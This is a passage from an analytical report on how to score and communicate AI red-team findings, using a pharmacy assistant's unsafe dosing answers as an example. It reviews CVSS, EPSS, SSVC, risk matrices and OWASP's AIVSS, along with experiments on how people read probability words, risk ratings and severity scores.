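| Risk matrix | Likelihood and severity, in bands | Low or medium, depending on exposure |
| OWASP's AIVSS 0.8 | Severity of a flaw in an AI agent, from 0 to 10 | 2.4 to 6.2 |
| CERT/CC's draft for AI agents | How soon to work on a repair | Anything from defer to out-of-cycle |

### CVSS and EPSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual way to rate software flaws. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US standards agency, warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". FIRST, the non-profit that owns the system, gives similar advice. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), base scores measure severity, and nobody should use them alone. Version 3.1 was still the most used in 2024, according to *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024),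 and it has a formula simple enough to work through by hand. For a flaw that affects only the system it is in, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each takes the value 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The other four factors describe how easily an attacker can reach the flaw, how complex the attack is, what access rights it requires and whether another user has to take part. If there is no impact, the score is 0.

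Anyone on the internet can question the pharmacy's assistant, so the exploitability part of its CVSS score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The impact part depends on what "integrity" means. A scorer who takes it to mean the safety of stored data will give the finding a 0, because nobody altered any data. One who counts a wrong dose as a small loss of integrity adds 1.41 and gets 5.3 ("medium"). One who counts it as a large loss gets 7.5 ("high"). All three can defend their answer, since the designers of CVSS weren't thinking of a system that works as built and gives bad advice.

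The formula has no term for the failure rate. The nearest is attack complexity, which has only two values. Choosing "high" because the failure appears in fewer than 1 in 100 conversations would lower the score from 5.3 to 3.7, but a failure in 1 in a million conversations would get the same reduction. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) had a similar difficulty using CVSS 3.1 to rank attacks on language model systems. Some attacks, such as flooding a service with prompts to run up its costs, do not fit the scheme. Approximating them with the available factors gave different kinds of attack similar exploitability values, which made the ranking less informative. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for a new AI risk scale, adds that weaknesses in AI systems tend to change over time as the systems drift.

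Version 4.0 of CVSS has optional metrics for the current threat and for the setting in which the product runs. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the official specification, assumes the highest severity for any that are left blank, so missing information raises the score. Version 3.1 also had an optional metric for confidence in the report itself, but it could lower a score by at most 8 percent, and version 4.0 dropped it. Engineers therefore can't tell from a score of 7.5 alone how much the scorer knew about the flaw.

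The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) covers only likelihood. Its score is a daily estimate of the probability that exploitation activity will appear in the next 30 days, according to *EPSS Model*, a page from Empirical Security, the company that builds it. In *EPSS V5 Is Here*, the company argues for the system on the grounds that a team that fixes every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7 or more may have to deal with over half of all those published, most of which nobody will ever exploit. The company measures how well the model ranks exploited flaws above harmless ones, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. Version 5, released in June 2026, scored 0.633, up from 0.514 for version 4 on the same data.

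EPSS can't score the dosing failure because it covers only the 318,000 or so entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and a customer asking an ordinary question isn't exploiting anything. But it comes closer than the other scales to what the pharmacy's engineers need, because it gives a probability over a stated period and its makers calibrate it against what happens. The nearest equivalent for AI output is OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations.

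### SSVC

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) leads to an action instead of a number. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute created it in 2019 with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. Its designers at the institute objected that CVSS takes technical severity as its basic concept and does not address decisions, so they started from the decision instead.

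CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Creation* sets out the version for a company that has to repair its own product. The team answers four questions:

- Has anyone exploited the flaw, or published a way to do so?
- How useful is it to an attacker, given how easily an attack can be automated and how much each target is worth?
- Does it give an attacker partial or total control?
- Is the effect on public safety minimal or significant?

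A table then gives the priority for each of the 36 combinations of answers. "Defer" means doing no work for now. "Scheduled" means making the repair during regular maintenance, "out-of-cycle" means taking resources from other projects, and "immediate" means using everyone available.

For the dosing failure, a team would naturally answer that there is no exploitation, little use to an attacker, partial control and a significant effect on safety. These answers lead to "scheduled", which seems reasonable for a team that doesn't yet know the exposure. If the team considered the safety effect negligible, the result would be "defer". If the testers published their three conversations and the team counted them as a public method of attack, the result would be "out-of-cycle", even if customers kept getting unsafe answers at the same rate.

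The table is less useful to a team with many safety findings. A "significant" safety effect starts at harm that CERT/CC calls marginal, and 17 of the 18 combinations with a significant safety effect call for interrupting other work, which a team can't do for every finding.

Teams can change the table, however. CERT/CC's *Tree Customization* recommends writing down the priority for every combination, so that two teams that accept different levels of risk can find exactly which cases they disagree on. The pharmacy could replace the question about exploitation with one that asks whether the expected number of unsafe answers is clearly below break-even, clearly above it, or too uncertain to call. The uncertain case could lead to "check the logs this week". SSVC currently has no measure of confidence, but this change would let weak evidence lead to a different action rather than a lower score.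 The pharmacist could also see the rule before anyone applied it to a finding.

### Risk matrices

The pharmacy might use this risk matrix, with average losses across the top:

| Failures a month | $10–100 each | $100–1,000 each | $1,000–10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–1,000 | Medium | High | High |
| 10–100 | Low | Medium | High |
| 1–10 | Low | Low | Medium |

If all real conversations resemble the tests, the dosing failure happens about 375 times a month at an average loss of $20, for an expected loss of $7,500 a month. The matrix rates it "medium". Suppose the testers also found that the assistant applies the wrong insurance discount 90 times a month, at a loss of $90 each time, and gives the wrong opening hours 110 times a month, which costs customers $11 each in wasted trips. The matrix rates the insurance problem "low" and the opening hours problem "medium", so a team that followed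 it would correct the opening hours first, even though that problem costs $1,210 a month and the insurance problem costs $8,100.

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that careful design can't remove this kind of error. For example, suppose the low and medium cells in the middle row meet at a loss of $100. A failure in the top right corner of the low cell might happen 99 times a month at $99 each, for a total of $9,801. One in the bottom left corner of the medium cell might happen 11 times a month at $101 each, for a total of $1,111. The same reversal happens along any edge between two ratings, because lines of equal expected loss are curves and the cells are rectangles. Cox concluded that cells with the top and bottom ratings can never share an edge if every top-rated risk is to exceed every bottom-rated one.

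The errors are worst when severe failures are rare and common ones are mild, as is often the case. In a two-by-two matrix where likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1 and the bands divide at 0.5, a failure with likelihood 0.6 and severity 0.15 is rated "medium" because one of its values is in the upper band, but its expected loss is only 0.09. A failure with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is rated "low", though its expected loss is 0.14. If every failure's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, as here, every "medium" failure is a smaller risk than every "low" one. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, since a team would do better picking at random.

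Defenders of matrices reply that matrices are quick to use and get people talking. An engineer who puts the dosing failure in the bottom row and a pharmacist who puts it in the top row will soon discover that they disagree about exposure. The errors in the pharmacy's matrix are also limited, because each band covers a factor of ten. A failure can be at most ten times as bad as one with a higher rating, and no "low" failure is worse than a "high" one. The uncertainty about exposure is a bigger problem for the team than misranking, since it is a factor of 100.

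This is a fair defence of using a matrix in a meeting. It works less well once the rating goes into a ticket, because an engineer who sees only "medium" can't see the disagreement behind it. If the team already has the two numbers, multiplying them takes no longer than finding the right cell. A matrix saves time mainly when the numbers are guesses, but it doesn't mark them as guesses, though a tester could put the finding in two cells, one for high exposure and one for low.

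### Scales for AI agents

The most developed AI-specific scale is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks. Version 0.8 dates from March 2026 and covers AI agents, which plan and act through tools such as email or databases. The idea is that an ordinary flaw does more damage in a system that can act on its own. The scorer starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adds part of the distance to 10:

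Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The ten factors include autonomy, access to tools, memory, and the agent's ability to modify itself. Each factor gets a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 0.5 for a theoretical attack, 0.97 once somebody has demonstrated it, and 1 if attackers are using it. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or no safeguards down to 0.67 for strong ones.

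The pharmacy's assistant takes no actions, so its factors add up to only about 2.5: 1 for unpredictable answers with weak safeguards, and 0.5 each for natural language use, partly opaque reasoning and memory within a conversation. The result is 2.4 (10 × 0.25 × 0.97) with a CVSS score of 0 and 6.2 with a CVSS score of 5, so the disagreement about what counts as integrity still affects the score on the new scale.

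OWASP recognises that agents behave probabilistically and argues that assessment should move from "exploitability" to "probability", but its scoring formula has no input for a measured probability. An assistant that fails in 3 of 400 conversations can get the same score as one that fails in 300. Unpredictable behaviour raises the score, so an assistant that gave every customer the same unsafe dose would score 1.5 instead of 2.4.

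OWASP's AIVSS also has no input for confidence, and its default values are close to the worst case. OWASP reasons that safeguards for agents are often incomplete or untested, so scorers should assume they don't work until someone shows that they do. This gives teams an incentive to test their safeguards, but it also pushes most scores towards the top. OWASP's first seven worked examples start with CVSS scores between 5.8 and 9.4 and end with AIVSS scores between 8.9 and 10. The number rated critical rises from two to six. OWASP advises treating all scores in the same severity band as equivalent, so a team with those seven findings would have six tied for highest severity.

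The breakdown behind the score may be more useful to an engineer than the score itself. When most of a rating comes from the uplift, OWASP recommends restricting what the agent can do rather than patching the technical flaw. For example, if a failure is dangerous because the agent can send email without approval, an engineer could require approval.

OWASP is also working on an SSVC-style decision table to turn ratings into actions. CERT/CC's *AIVSS* is an unfinished draft of such a table. One of its three questions is again whether anyone has exploited the flaw, and the others are how much autonomy the agent has and how far the damage could spread. The pharmacy's assistant best fits the lowest level of autonomy, "copilot", although the definition assumes human oversight and no pharmacist checks the answers before customers see them. With no known exploitation, the priority then depends entirely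 on the damage. "Contained" damage, such as damage limited to a single user's data, leads to "defer", while "critical" damage, which includes physical harm, leads to "out-of-cycle". A wrong dose affects one customer at a time but can cause physical harm, so the team could argue for either priority.

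## Experiments on how people read probabilities and risk ratings

A tester who writes "uncommon" on a form, or puts a finding in the "medium" cell of a matrix, relies on the engineer to interpret the rating roughly as intended. Most psychology experiments on how people read such ratings have used forecasts of weather, floods and climate change. Some experiments measure what people think a rating means, and others measure what people do after reading it.

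### Probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gives its probability words fixed meanings, such as "very likely" for a probability above 90 percent. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, a few of them slightly altered. For each sentence, participants estimated the probability the authors had in mind and its lowest and highest possible values. Some participants saw no definitions, others could click a button to see the official ones, and the rest saw a numerical range next to the word in every sentence.

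| Word | Official meaning | Median estimate, no range in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers differed more than the medians show. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent. When the sentences gave no range, 64 percent of participants put at least two of the words in the wrong order. The results for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" may look worse than they should, because several of those sentences contained double negatives, such as "unlikely that there has not been" significant warming, which probably confused some participants.

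Putting a range in the sentence cut the share of estimates outside the official meaning from 53 to 41 percent. The clickable definitions had a smaller effect. With them, 13.5 percent of the ranges participants gave for the four words lay entirely within the official ranges, compared with 6.1 percent without guidance. An engineer who sees "important" on a Microsoft ticket is in much the same position as the participants with clickable definitions, since the definition is on another page.

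Budescu and other researchers later repeated the comparison in 25 samples and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, readers took the panel's words to mean something closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, according to Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. Most people put "very likely" at around 70 percent. Adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme words, Fordham University reported. Even so, only 40 percent of people shown the numbers gave a figure that matched the official meaning. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma, who covered the study for SciDev.Net, that readers' own opinions about the climate may have influenced their answers. An engineer's pride in a model could similarly affect how they read a tester's estimate.

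Another approach is to change the definitions to fit how people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. They based cut-off points on how American participants used the four words, then checked them against answers from Australia and Britain. About 40 percent of those answers fitted the new definitions, compared with 26 percent for the official ones. The new ranges for the extreme words are wider, which makes it easier for answers to fall within them. A second study found a similar advantage with intelligence analysts, so the problem extends beyond the public.

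Intelligence agencies have official vocabularies for expressing uncertainty. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) point out that vague probabilities are common and deliberate in national security, where official guidelines tell American analysts to describe uncertainty in words. In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) reanalysed an earlier experiment because they considered its measure of agreement too harsh. Using a fairer measure, they still concluded that the agencies' methods do not get writers and readers to agree on what the words mean.

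Words work even less well for failure rates like the pharmacy's. The chance of an unsafe answer in any one conversation is 0.75 percent, which is "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC's scale (below 1 percent). But even if only 500 conversations a month meet the testers' conditions, the chance of at least one unsafe answer that month is about 98 percent, which is "very likely". A tester could honestly use either phrase, and the two would probably lead to different decisions. Budescu and colleagues recommend defining the event as precisely as possible before attaching a probability to it, which a field that asks only for "prevalence" doesn't do.

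### Ranges and trust

Testers may worry that a range such as "0.15 to 2.2 percent" makes them look incompetent. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) studied whether admitting uncertainty about a number makes its source less credible. According to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, people who saw the uncertainty expressed numerically became less confident in the number but did not lose trust in its source. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) describe a growing body of research with similar findings. They thought it unclear how far these findings applied during the COVID-19 pandemic, so they surveyed 10,519 people in several countries.

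Readers also notice how wide a range is. Budescu and colleagues gave one group the IPCC's broad ranges and another group narrower ones, 5 or 10 percentage points wide. Participants' own lowest and highest values for "very likely" were 23 points apart in the broad group and 11 in the narrow one. This suggests that people take a narrow range as a sign of better knowledge even without an explanation, so writers may be able to use a range to convey confidence as well as likelihood.

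An engineer is right to be less confident in an uncertain number, but this could also make them less willing to act. Asking people about trust can't show whether that happens, so experiments need to examine their decisions.

### Salting the roads

The most useful experiments on decisions are in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), a psychology thesis from the University of Washington. Students played a computer game in which they ran a road maintenance company. Each day they saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000. Not salting was free unless the temperature fell to freezing, which brought a $6,000 penalty. Salting was therefore worth the money when the chance of freezing was at least 17 percent. Engineers face the same kind of choice when they decide whether to pay for a fix or risk the failure.

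In the first experiment, 304 students played for 120 days. All of them saw the expected temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100. Others saw a recommendation from a computer system that applied the 17 percent rule, but not the rule itself or the probability. LeClerc scored decisions by their expected cost, so lucky gambles earned no credit.

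| What players saw with the temperature | Average avoidable loss per day | Trust in forecasts (1–5) | Failed to salt when the chance was just above 17% | Salted when it was below 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | $330 | 2.1 | 51% | 30% |
| Recommendation only | $293 | 2.2 | 51% | 22% |
| Percentage | $223 | 2.6 | 65% | 10% |
| Days out of 100 | $205 | 2.8 | 54% | 21% |

A stated probability removed about a third of the avoidable loss and raised trust. A recommendation alone made no significant difference to either. This counts against severity ratings, which are often recommendations without the reasoning. *Communication of uncertainty in weather forecasts* (Marimo, Kaplan and colleagues, 2012), a small study at the University of Exeter, also favours stating the uncertainty. Undergraduates earned money for choosing the most likely of several temperature outcomes, and those given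 uncertainty information chose better on average. They also answered faster when the information was in a graph instead of a table.

However, the benefit in the salting game appeared only among the 150 players who began with relatively accurate forecasts. The other 134 began with forecasts whose errors were twice as large, and what they saw beside the temperature made no significant difference for them. Their decisions and their trust remained worse after the forecasts improved. LeClerc concluded that players did not regain trust once they had lost it. If the same is true of engineers, a red team's first few reports may matter more than the format of the later ones.

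The column for chances just above 17 percent is the most relevant to AI failures, which are often rare but worth fixing. In that column, players who saw a percentage chose wrongly 65 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for players who saw only a temperature. A 20 percent chance of freezing probably seemed too small to spend money on. Among players who described their cut-off for salting, the average was about 31 percent for those who saw percentages and 27 days for those who saw days out of 100. Only 2 of the 155 players who were shown a probability said they had compared the cost of salting with the penalty.

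The pharmacy's engineers could make the same mistake. A failure rate of 0.75 percent sounds negligible, but if real conversations resemble the tests, it is more than twice the break-even rate of 0.31 percent. Reporting only the percentage may therefore make engineers less likely to fix the problem than reporting no number.

Explaining the threshold didn't improve decisions or trust in LeClerc's second experiment, with 169 students. Some players got the arithmetic behind the recommendations, and others got a plain-language account of why following them would lead to better results in the long run. But neither group saw the chance of freezing on a given night, so they couldn't compare it with the threshold themselves.

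A third experiment, with 178 students, combined the recommendation with a probability. Players who saw both did better than players who saw only the temperature, by $87 a day when the probability was given as a percentage and $67 when it was given as days out of 100. LeClerc argues that the combination is best, but the experiment had no group that saw only a probability, so it can't show what the recommendation added. An abstract for a conference talk on the road-salting work, *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, reports no improvement from adding the recommendation. When the chance was just above 17 percent, players who saw both failed to salt about as often as the others. None of the three experiments showed players the probability next to the break-even point, as the pharmacy's testers would if they wrote "0.75 percent, and a fix pays for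 itself above 0.31".

### False alarms

Most good warnings about a rare and costly event will be false alarms. In the accurate-forecast part of the salting game, the system recommended salting on 42 of 60 nights, and it did not freeze on 25 of those 42. The recommendations were still right because a missed freeze cost six times as much as the salt. But players followed them for an average of only three days before giving up.

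LeClerc ran another experiment to test whether fewer false alarms would help. In it, 388 students played for 60 days with a $5,000 penalty, which made salting worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent. Depending on the group, the system recommended salting at a 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent chance of freezing, and between 68 and 53 percent of its warnings were false alarms. Half the groups with recommendations also saw the chance of freezing, and a control group saw only the temperature.

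Players who had the most cautious system but saw no probability did no better than the control group, with decisions in both groups having an average expected cost of about $1,084 a night. Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, but raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent made no significant difference to decisions, trust or willingness to follow the advice. Adding the probability had a clearer effect, reducing the average expected cost across all the thresholds from $1,052 to $1,002 and raising trust from 2.5 to 2.7 on a six-point scale. At the 20 percent threshold, players were also more likely to follow the advice when they could see the probability.

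People who receive many warnings seem to cope better if they know how likely each one is to come true. The experiment doesn't show that false alarms are harmless, because more than half the warnings were false in every group. A red team that reduced its share of false alarms from 60 percent to 10 might see a much larger benefit. In the journal article on this research, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) treat past false alarms as one of probably many reasons people ignore weather warnings.

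Evidence from real disasters is mixed. *False alarms and near misses* (UCL Warning Research Centre, 2023) reports that warnings about hazards with many false alarms prompt less action over time, and advises agencies that openness can reduce scepticism. But LeClerc cites a hurricane study in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would do so again.

The students learned the temperature after each decision, but engineers often can't tell whether a warning about an AI failure was false. An engineer who closes the pharmacy ticket may never hear about a customer who took the wrong dose. One who gets 20 safe answers while trying to reproduce the failure may dismiss the report as a false alarm. The testers can partly guard against that dismissal by stating beforehand that they expect about one unsafe answer in 130 attempts, so that the engineer knows 20 safe answers in a row are likely.

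### Reading a risk matrix

In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested whether people understand these grids, which Cox proved can put risks in the wrong order. They ran two randomised online experiments with members of the British public, matched to the population by age and sex. The matrix had five levels of likelihood and five of impact, and each level stood for a value five times as high as the one before, as the likelihood bands do in the UK's National Risk Register. Participants answered 18 questions comparing flood risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more.

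The first experiment, with 1,426 people, compared three matrix shapes with a short paragraph of text. People who read the text got 7.2 questions right on average, and people with a standard matrix got 7.6, not a significant difference. People with a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right did slightly better than those who read the text, averaging 7.75.

In the second experiment, with 1,273 people, Sutherland and colleagues also varied the labels on the scales. Half the participants saw the levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Both groups learned from the instructions that each level was five times the previous one. The average score was 7.6 with the ordinary labels and 10.4 with the multiplying ones. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people with the multiplying labels could answer by reading the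 scale. Most of the advantage remained after the researchers removed those questions.

The labels mattered much more than the grid. People who read plain text with the multiplying numbers and a separate key scored 10.9 out of 18, about the same as the best matrix group's 11.1. The score fell to 9.2 when the key's information was put inside the text, perhaps because the sentences became long and dense. A red team that writes a short description with sensible numbers loses little by leaving out the matrix, at least when it has only one or two risks to describe, as in these experiments. Even the best groups got about 7 of the 18 questions wrong. *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind the study, reports that people got 7 of the 18 questions right with the usual design and 11 with the new one.

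Overall, 42 percent of people preferred the ordinary labels and 35 percent the multiplying ones, even though the multiplying labels were easier to understand. Those who had used the multiplying labels liked both about equally. A team that chooses its report format by asking engineers which one they prefer may choose one they understand less well.

Sutherland and colleagues expressed every likelihood in their second experiment out of 500, because earlier research had found that people struggle to compare risks with different denominators, such as "1 in 100" and "1 in 500". Red team reports often mix denominators because each test has a different number of runs. The pharmacy's "3 of 400" and another finding of "2 of 150" are easier to compare as 7.5 and 13.3 per 1,000. The report still needs the original counts to show how little evidence there is.

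*Color and Risk Evaluation* quotes a 2023 study of coloured matrices in which Proto and colleagues note that the choice of colour can be arbitrary when no clear numerical cut-off separates the categories. An engineer may then see a bigger difference between a red cell and an amber one than the person who coloured them intended.

Sutherland and colleagues accept that numerical labels can make a rough guess look precise, but they consider vague language a greater danger. Their example is "serious possibility", which intelligence analysts have taken to mean anything from 20 to 80 percent.

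### Would engineers respond in the same way?

Most of these participants were students or members of the public. Engineers are probably better with numbers on average, but technical training doesn't remove the difficulties. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93 percent correctly read graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56 percent correctly read graphs with logarithmic scales, where each step multiplies the value. Engineering students in their third and fourth years had similar trouble. People who already use risk matrices may also react differently to a new design. The format made no difference to these users in the first matrix experiment, but there were too few of them to be sure.

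The findings about probability words probably apply best to engineers. Knowing statistics does not help an engineer work out what a particular tester means by "unlikely", and the intelligence analysts had the same trouble with these words as everyone else.

The students' decisions are harder to transfer to the engineer. A student who played the salting game well could win about $5 to $10. Many players used up their game money before the end, and LeClerc left the final month out of the main comparison because some of them might have stopped trying. Players also paid for both the salt and the damage, whereas at the pharmacy the engineer's team spends its own time on the fix and a customer suffers most of the harm from a wrong dose. An engineer might need more persuading than a student did, or less, if the thought of poisoning a customer matters more to the engineer than $6,000 of game money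 did to the student.

The biggest difference is that LeClerc made sure the probabilities were reliable. Nights given a 10 to 16 percent chance of freezing did freeze about 11 percent of the time, and even when the temperature forecasts were poor, the stated chance of freezing accounted for the larger errors. The thesis distinguishes uncertainty about whether an event will happen from uncertainty about the probability itself, and covers only the first. A red team's main problem is the second. The pharmacy's estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, and students who relied on a probability that inaccurate would have lost money.

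A range is more honest, and the research on trust suggests that testers can give one without losing credibility. But the ranges in Budescu and colleagues' experiment were at most 50 percentage points wide, whereas the pharmacy's runs from less than one unsafe answer a month to more than a thousand. Engineers might reasonably conclude from such a range that nobody knows anything about the risk. It may be better to give two estimates and explain why they differ. The pharmacy could expect about 375 unsafe answers a month if customers ask the kind of questions the testers asked, and about 4 if only 1 in 100 customers does. This would follow Budescu and colleagues' advice to name the source of the uncertainty and say whether more research could reduce it, but their experiment did not test that advice.

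## Experiments on how developers and security staff judge reports

The participants in the experiments below rate security flaws at work, write software, or were studying for such jobs. Few of the people who played the salting game or read the flood matrices had any reason to be familiar with bug reports. The experiments below tested judgments of ordinary software and its risks, not of AI failures like the pharmacy's. Most measured ratings or understanding, and only one measured changes to code.

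### Whether raters agree on severity

For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues recruited 196 CVSS users with an average of 6.5 years of practice. Each participant scored four flaws from written descriptions, using CVSS 3.1. The researchers focused on three parts of the score that experienced raters had said cause arguments. The last column of the table gives the chance that two randomly chosen participants would agree, calculated from how the ratings split.

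| Part of the score | Flaw | Answers | Chance that two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the attack comes from | Malicious file in Google Chrome | 70% network, 30% local | 58% |
| Where the attack comes from | Malicious PDF in Adobe Acrobat | 60% local, 40% network | 52% |
| Whether another user has to take part | Web link that runs an attacker's code | 76% yes, 24% no | 64% |
| Whether another user has to take part | Web page with an attacker's code stored in it | 58% yes, 42% no | 51% |
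| Whether damage spreads beyond the flawed component ("scope") | Each of five flaws | About 60% no, 40% yes | 52% |

Scope had the worst results. According to CVSS's official examples, the damage spreads for the two web flaws in the table but not for the other three. Participants split in nearly the same way on all five, so their answers carried almost no information about the flaw. One participant compared asking 10 people for their opinion to 10 coin tosses. A majority vote wouldn't have helped, since the majority was wrong about both web flaws.

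The disagreement about user interaction would affect the pharmacy's rating. The assistant can give an unsafe dose only after a customer types a question, and raters could disagree about whether typing it counts as user interaction. If they treat the wrong dose as a large loss of integrity, the finding scores 7.5 ("high") without user interaction and 6.5 ("medium") with it.

Wunder and colleagues picked disputed parts of the score, so their results probably overstate disagreement about CVSS as a whole. Participants also worked alone, whereas at their workplaces about ten people usually contribute to a score. On the other hand, the researchers didn't analyse the three ratings of harm, because these depend too much on details of the system. Participants complained 67 times that they lacked the context to rate harm, compared with 20 times for the three disputed parts together. Red team reports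 on AI often lack the same kind of context.

Version 4.0 of CVSS, released after the experiment, drops the scope metric and distinguishes users who merely visit a page from those who have to do something unusual. These changes should settle some of these disagreements, but not the ones about harm.

Two of the flaws in the experiment fitted CVSS badly. One was a web server that reveals its version number, which helps an attacker look for known weaknesses but does no damage by itself. Only 9 percent of participants gave it a 0, the score for a flaw that does no damage, and the most common rating was "medium". One participant thought the score for one of these two flaws was too high and arbitrarily answered that an attacker would need physical access, which lowered it to "low". Someone worried about the dosing failure could likewise choose answers that produce a "high".

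### The same rater nine months later

Wunder and colleagues asked 59 of the participants to rescore two of the flaws they had scored originally, nine months later. Sixty-eight percent of these participants put at least one flaw in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed, 27 upwards and 24 downwards, so people hadn't simply become more cautious or more relaxed.

The figure needs some discounting because the researchers chose flaws for the follow-up that had divided people the first time, and because a small change can move a score across a boundary (6.9 is "medium" and 7.0 is "high"). But tracking systems use the same boundaries, so if a team sorts its tickets by severity, the dosing failure could move up or down the list depending on who rated it and when.

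About 85 percent of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80 percent still found it useful. One liked its questions but disliked the scoring. That seems sensible, because an engineer could learn more from the answers, and from any disagreement about them, than from the total score.

### Training, experience and confidence

Better-trained raters might agree more. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018) compared 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 security students, and 19 professionals who typically had six years of security experience. After an introductory seminar, participants had 90 minutes to score 30 flaws with version 3 of CVSS, which none of them had used before. Answers that differed from those of the expert group behind CVSS counted as errors.

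The untrained students were wrong 47 percent of the time about whether an attack is complex, compared with 35 percent for each trained group. Both groups of students were wrong 45 percent of the time about whether another user has to take part, compared with 28 percent for the professionals. This was the only part of the score on which professionals did significantly better than security students. Most wrong answers on the longer scales were off by a single step, such as "low" instead of "high", and the final scores were usually close to the official ones.

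So security training helped, but years on the job added little. Wunder and colleagues likewise found that people who had used CVSS for longer were no more accurate. Those who consulted the official documentation while scoring were more accurate, but only about a quarter of participants did this, and 30 percent had never read it. The documentation may not explain all of the difference, since careful people may be more likely both to look things up and to score accurately. Still, printing the relevant definition beside each question on a form would take very little effort.

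Allodi and colleagues also asked participants whether they were confident in each assessment. When participants were confident, their odds of error were about 30 percent lower for harm to confidentiality and 35 percent lower for harm to integrity. Confidence made no significant difference for the other five parts of the score. One untrained student was confident in an assessment that got every part of a flaw's score wrong. A field for the rater's confidence, which most reporting forms lack, would therefore be mildly useful for ratings of harm, but a description of the evidence would be better.

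### What the description leaves out or adds

When a flaw's description contained too little information to classify it, all three groups in Allodi and colleagues' study gave it a higher severity score than the experts did. People seem to assume the worst when they lack information, so a vague report could get a higher severity rating than a careful one, at least until engineers learn to distrust the team that writes vague reports.

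Adding detail doesn't always improve a report. *Identifying Relevant Information Cues for Vulnerability Assessment Using CVSS* (2018) tested, in an experiment with 67 students, how adding facts to the descriptions of flaws changed the scores. Some additions significantly affected errors on at least one part of the score. One flaw in a Cisco device was described as "post authentication" on the administrative interface. This was true but could mislead, since the attacker only has to reach that interface from inside the network, not log in to it.

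The pharmacy's testers could cause a similar misunderstanding by mentioning that they used a staff account, because an engineer might conclude that customers can't trigger the failure. If the account made no difference, or if nobody checked, the testers should say so in the report.

### Agreement about AI failures

These results suggest that raters would agree even less about how severe an AI failure is, because judging the harm from a model's answer requires knowing who reads it and what they do next. However, this is an inference from studies of ordinary software flaws, and agreement probably depends on the kind of failure.

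Narrower questions would probably help raters agree. In an experiment on warnings to programmers, reported in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues, 2018), two researchers graded each program's security using specific checks, such as whether an encryption key was long enough. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.76, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. By a different measure with the same endpoints, the CVSS users' agreement on scope was below 0.1. The measures aren't strictly comparable, and the two researchers shared a codebook, but the gap is large.

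For the pharmacy, a narrow question might be whether an answer exceeds the maximum dose on the label. Two pharmacists should nearly always agree on that, but they may well disagree on whether a customer who followed the advice would need treatment. It is better to discover that disagreement before one of them writes "severe" on a ticket.

The team could check by having both pharmacists rate the same 30 answers without conferring. The sample should include many doubtful answers, because if each pharmacist calls 90 percent of answers safe, they will agree 82 percent of the time even if they pick the unsafe ones at random (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82).

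### Tables and diagrams

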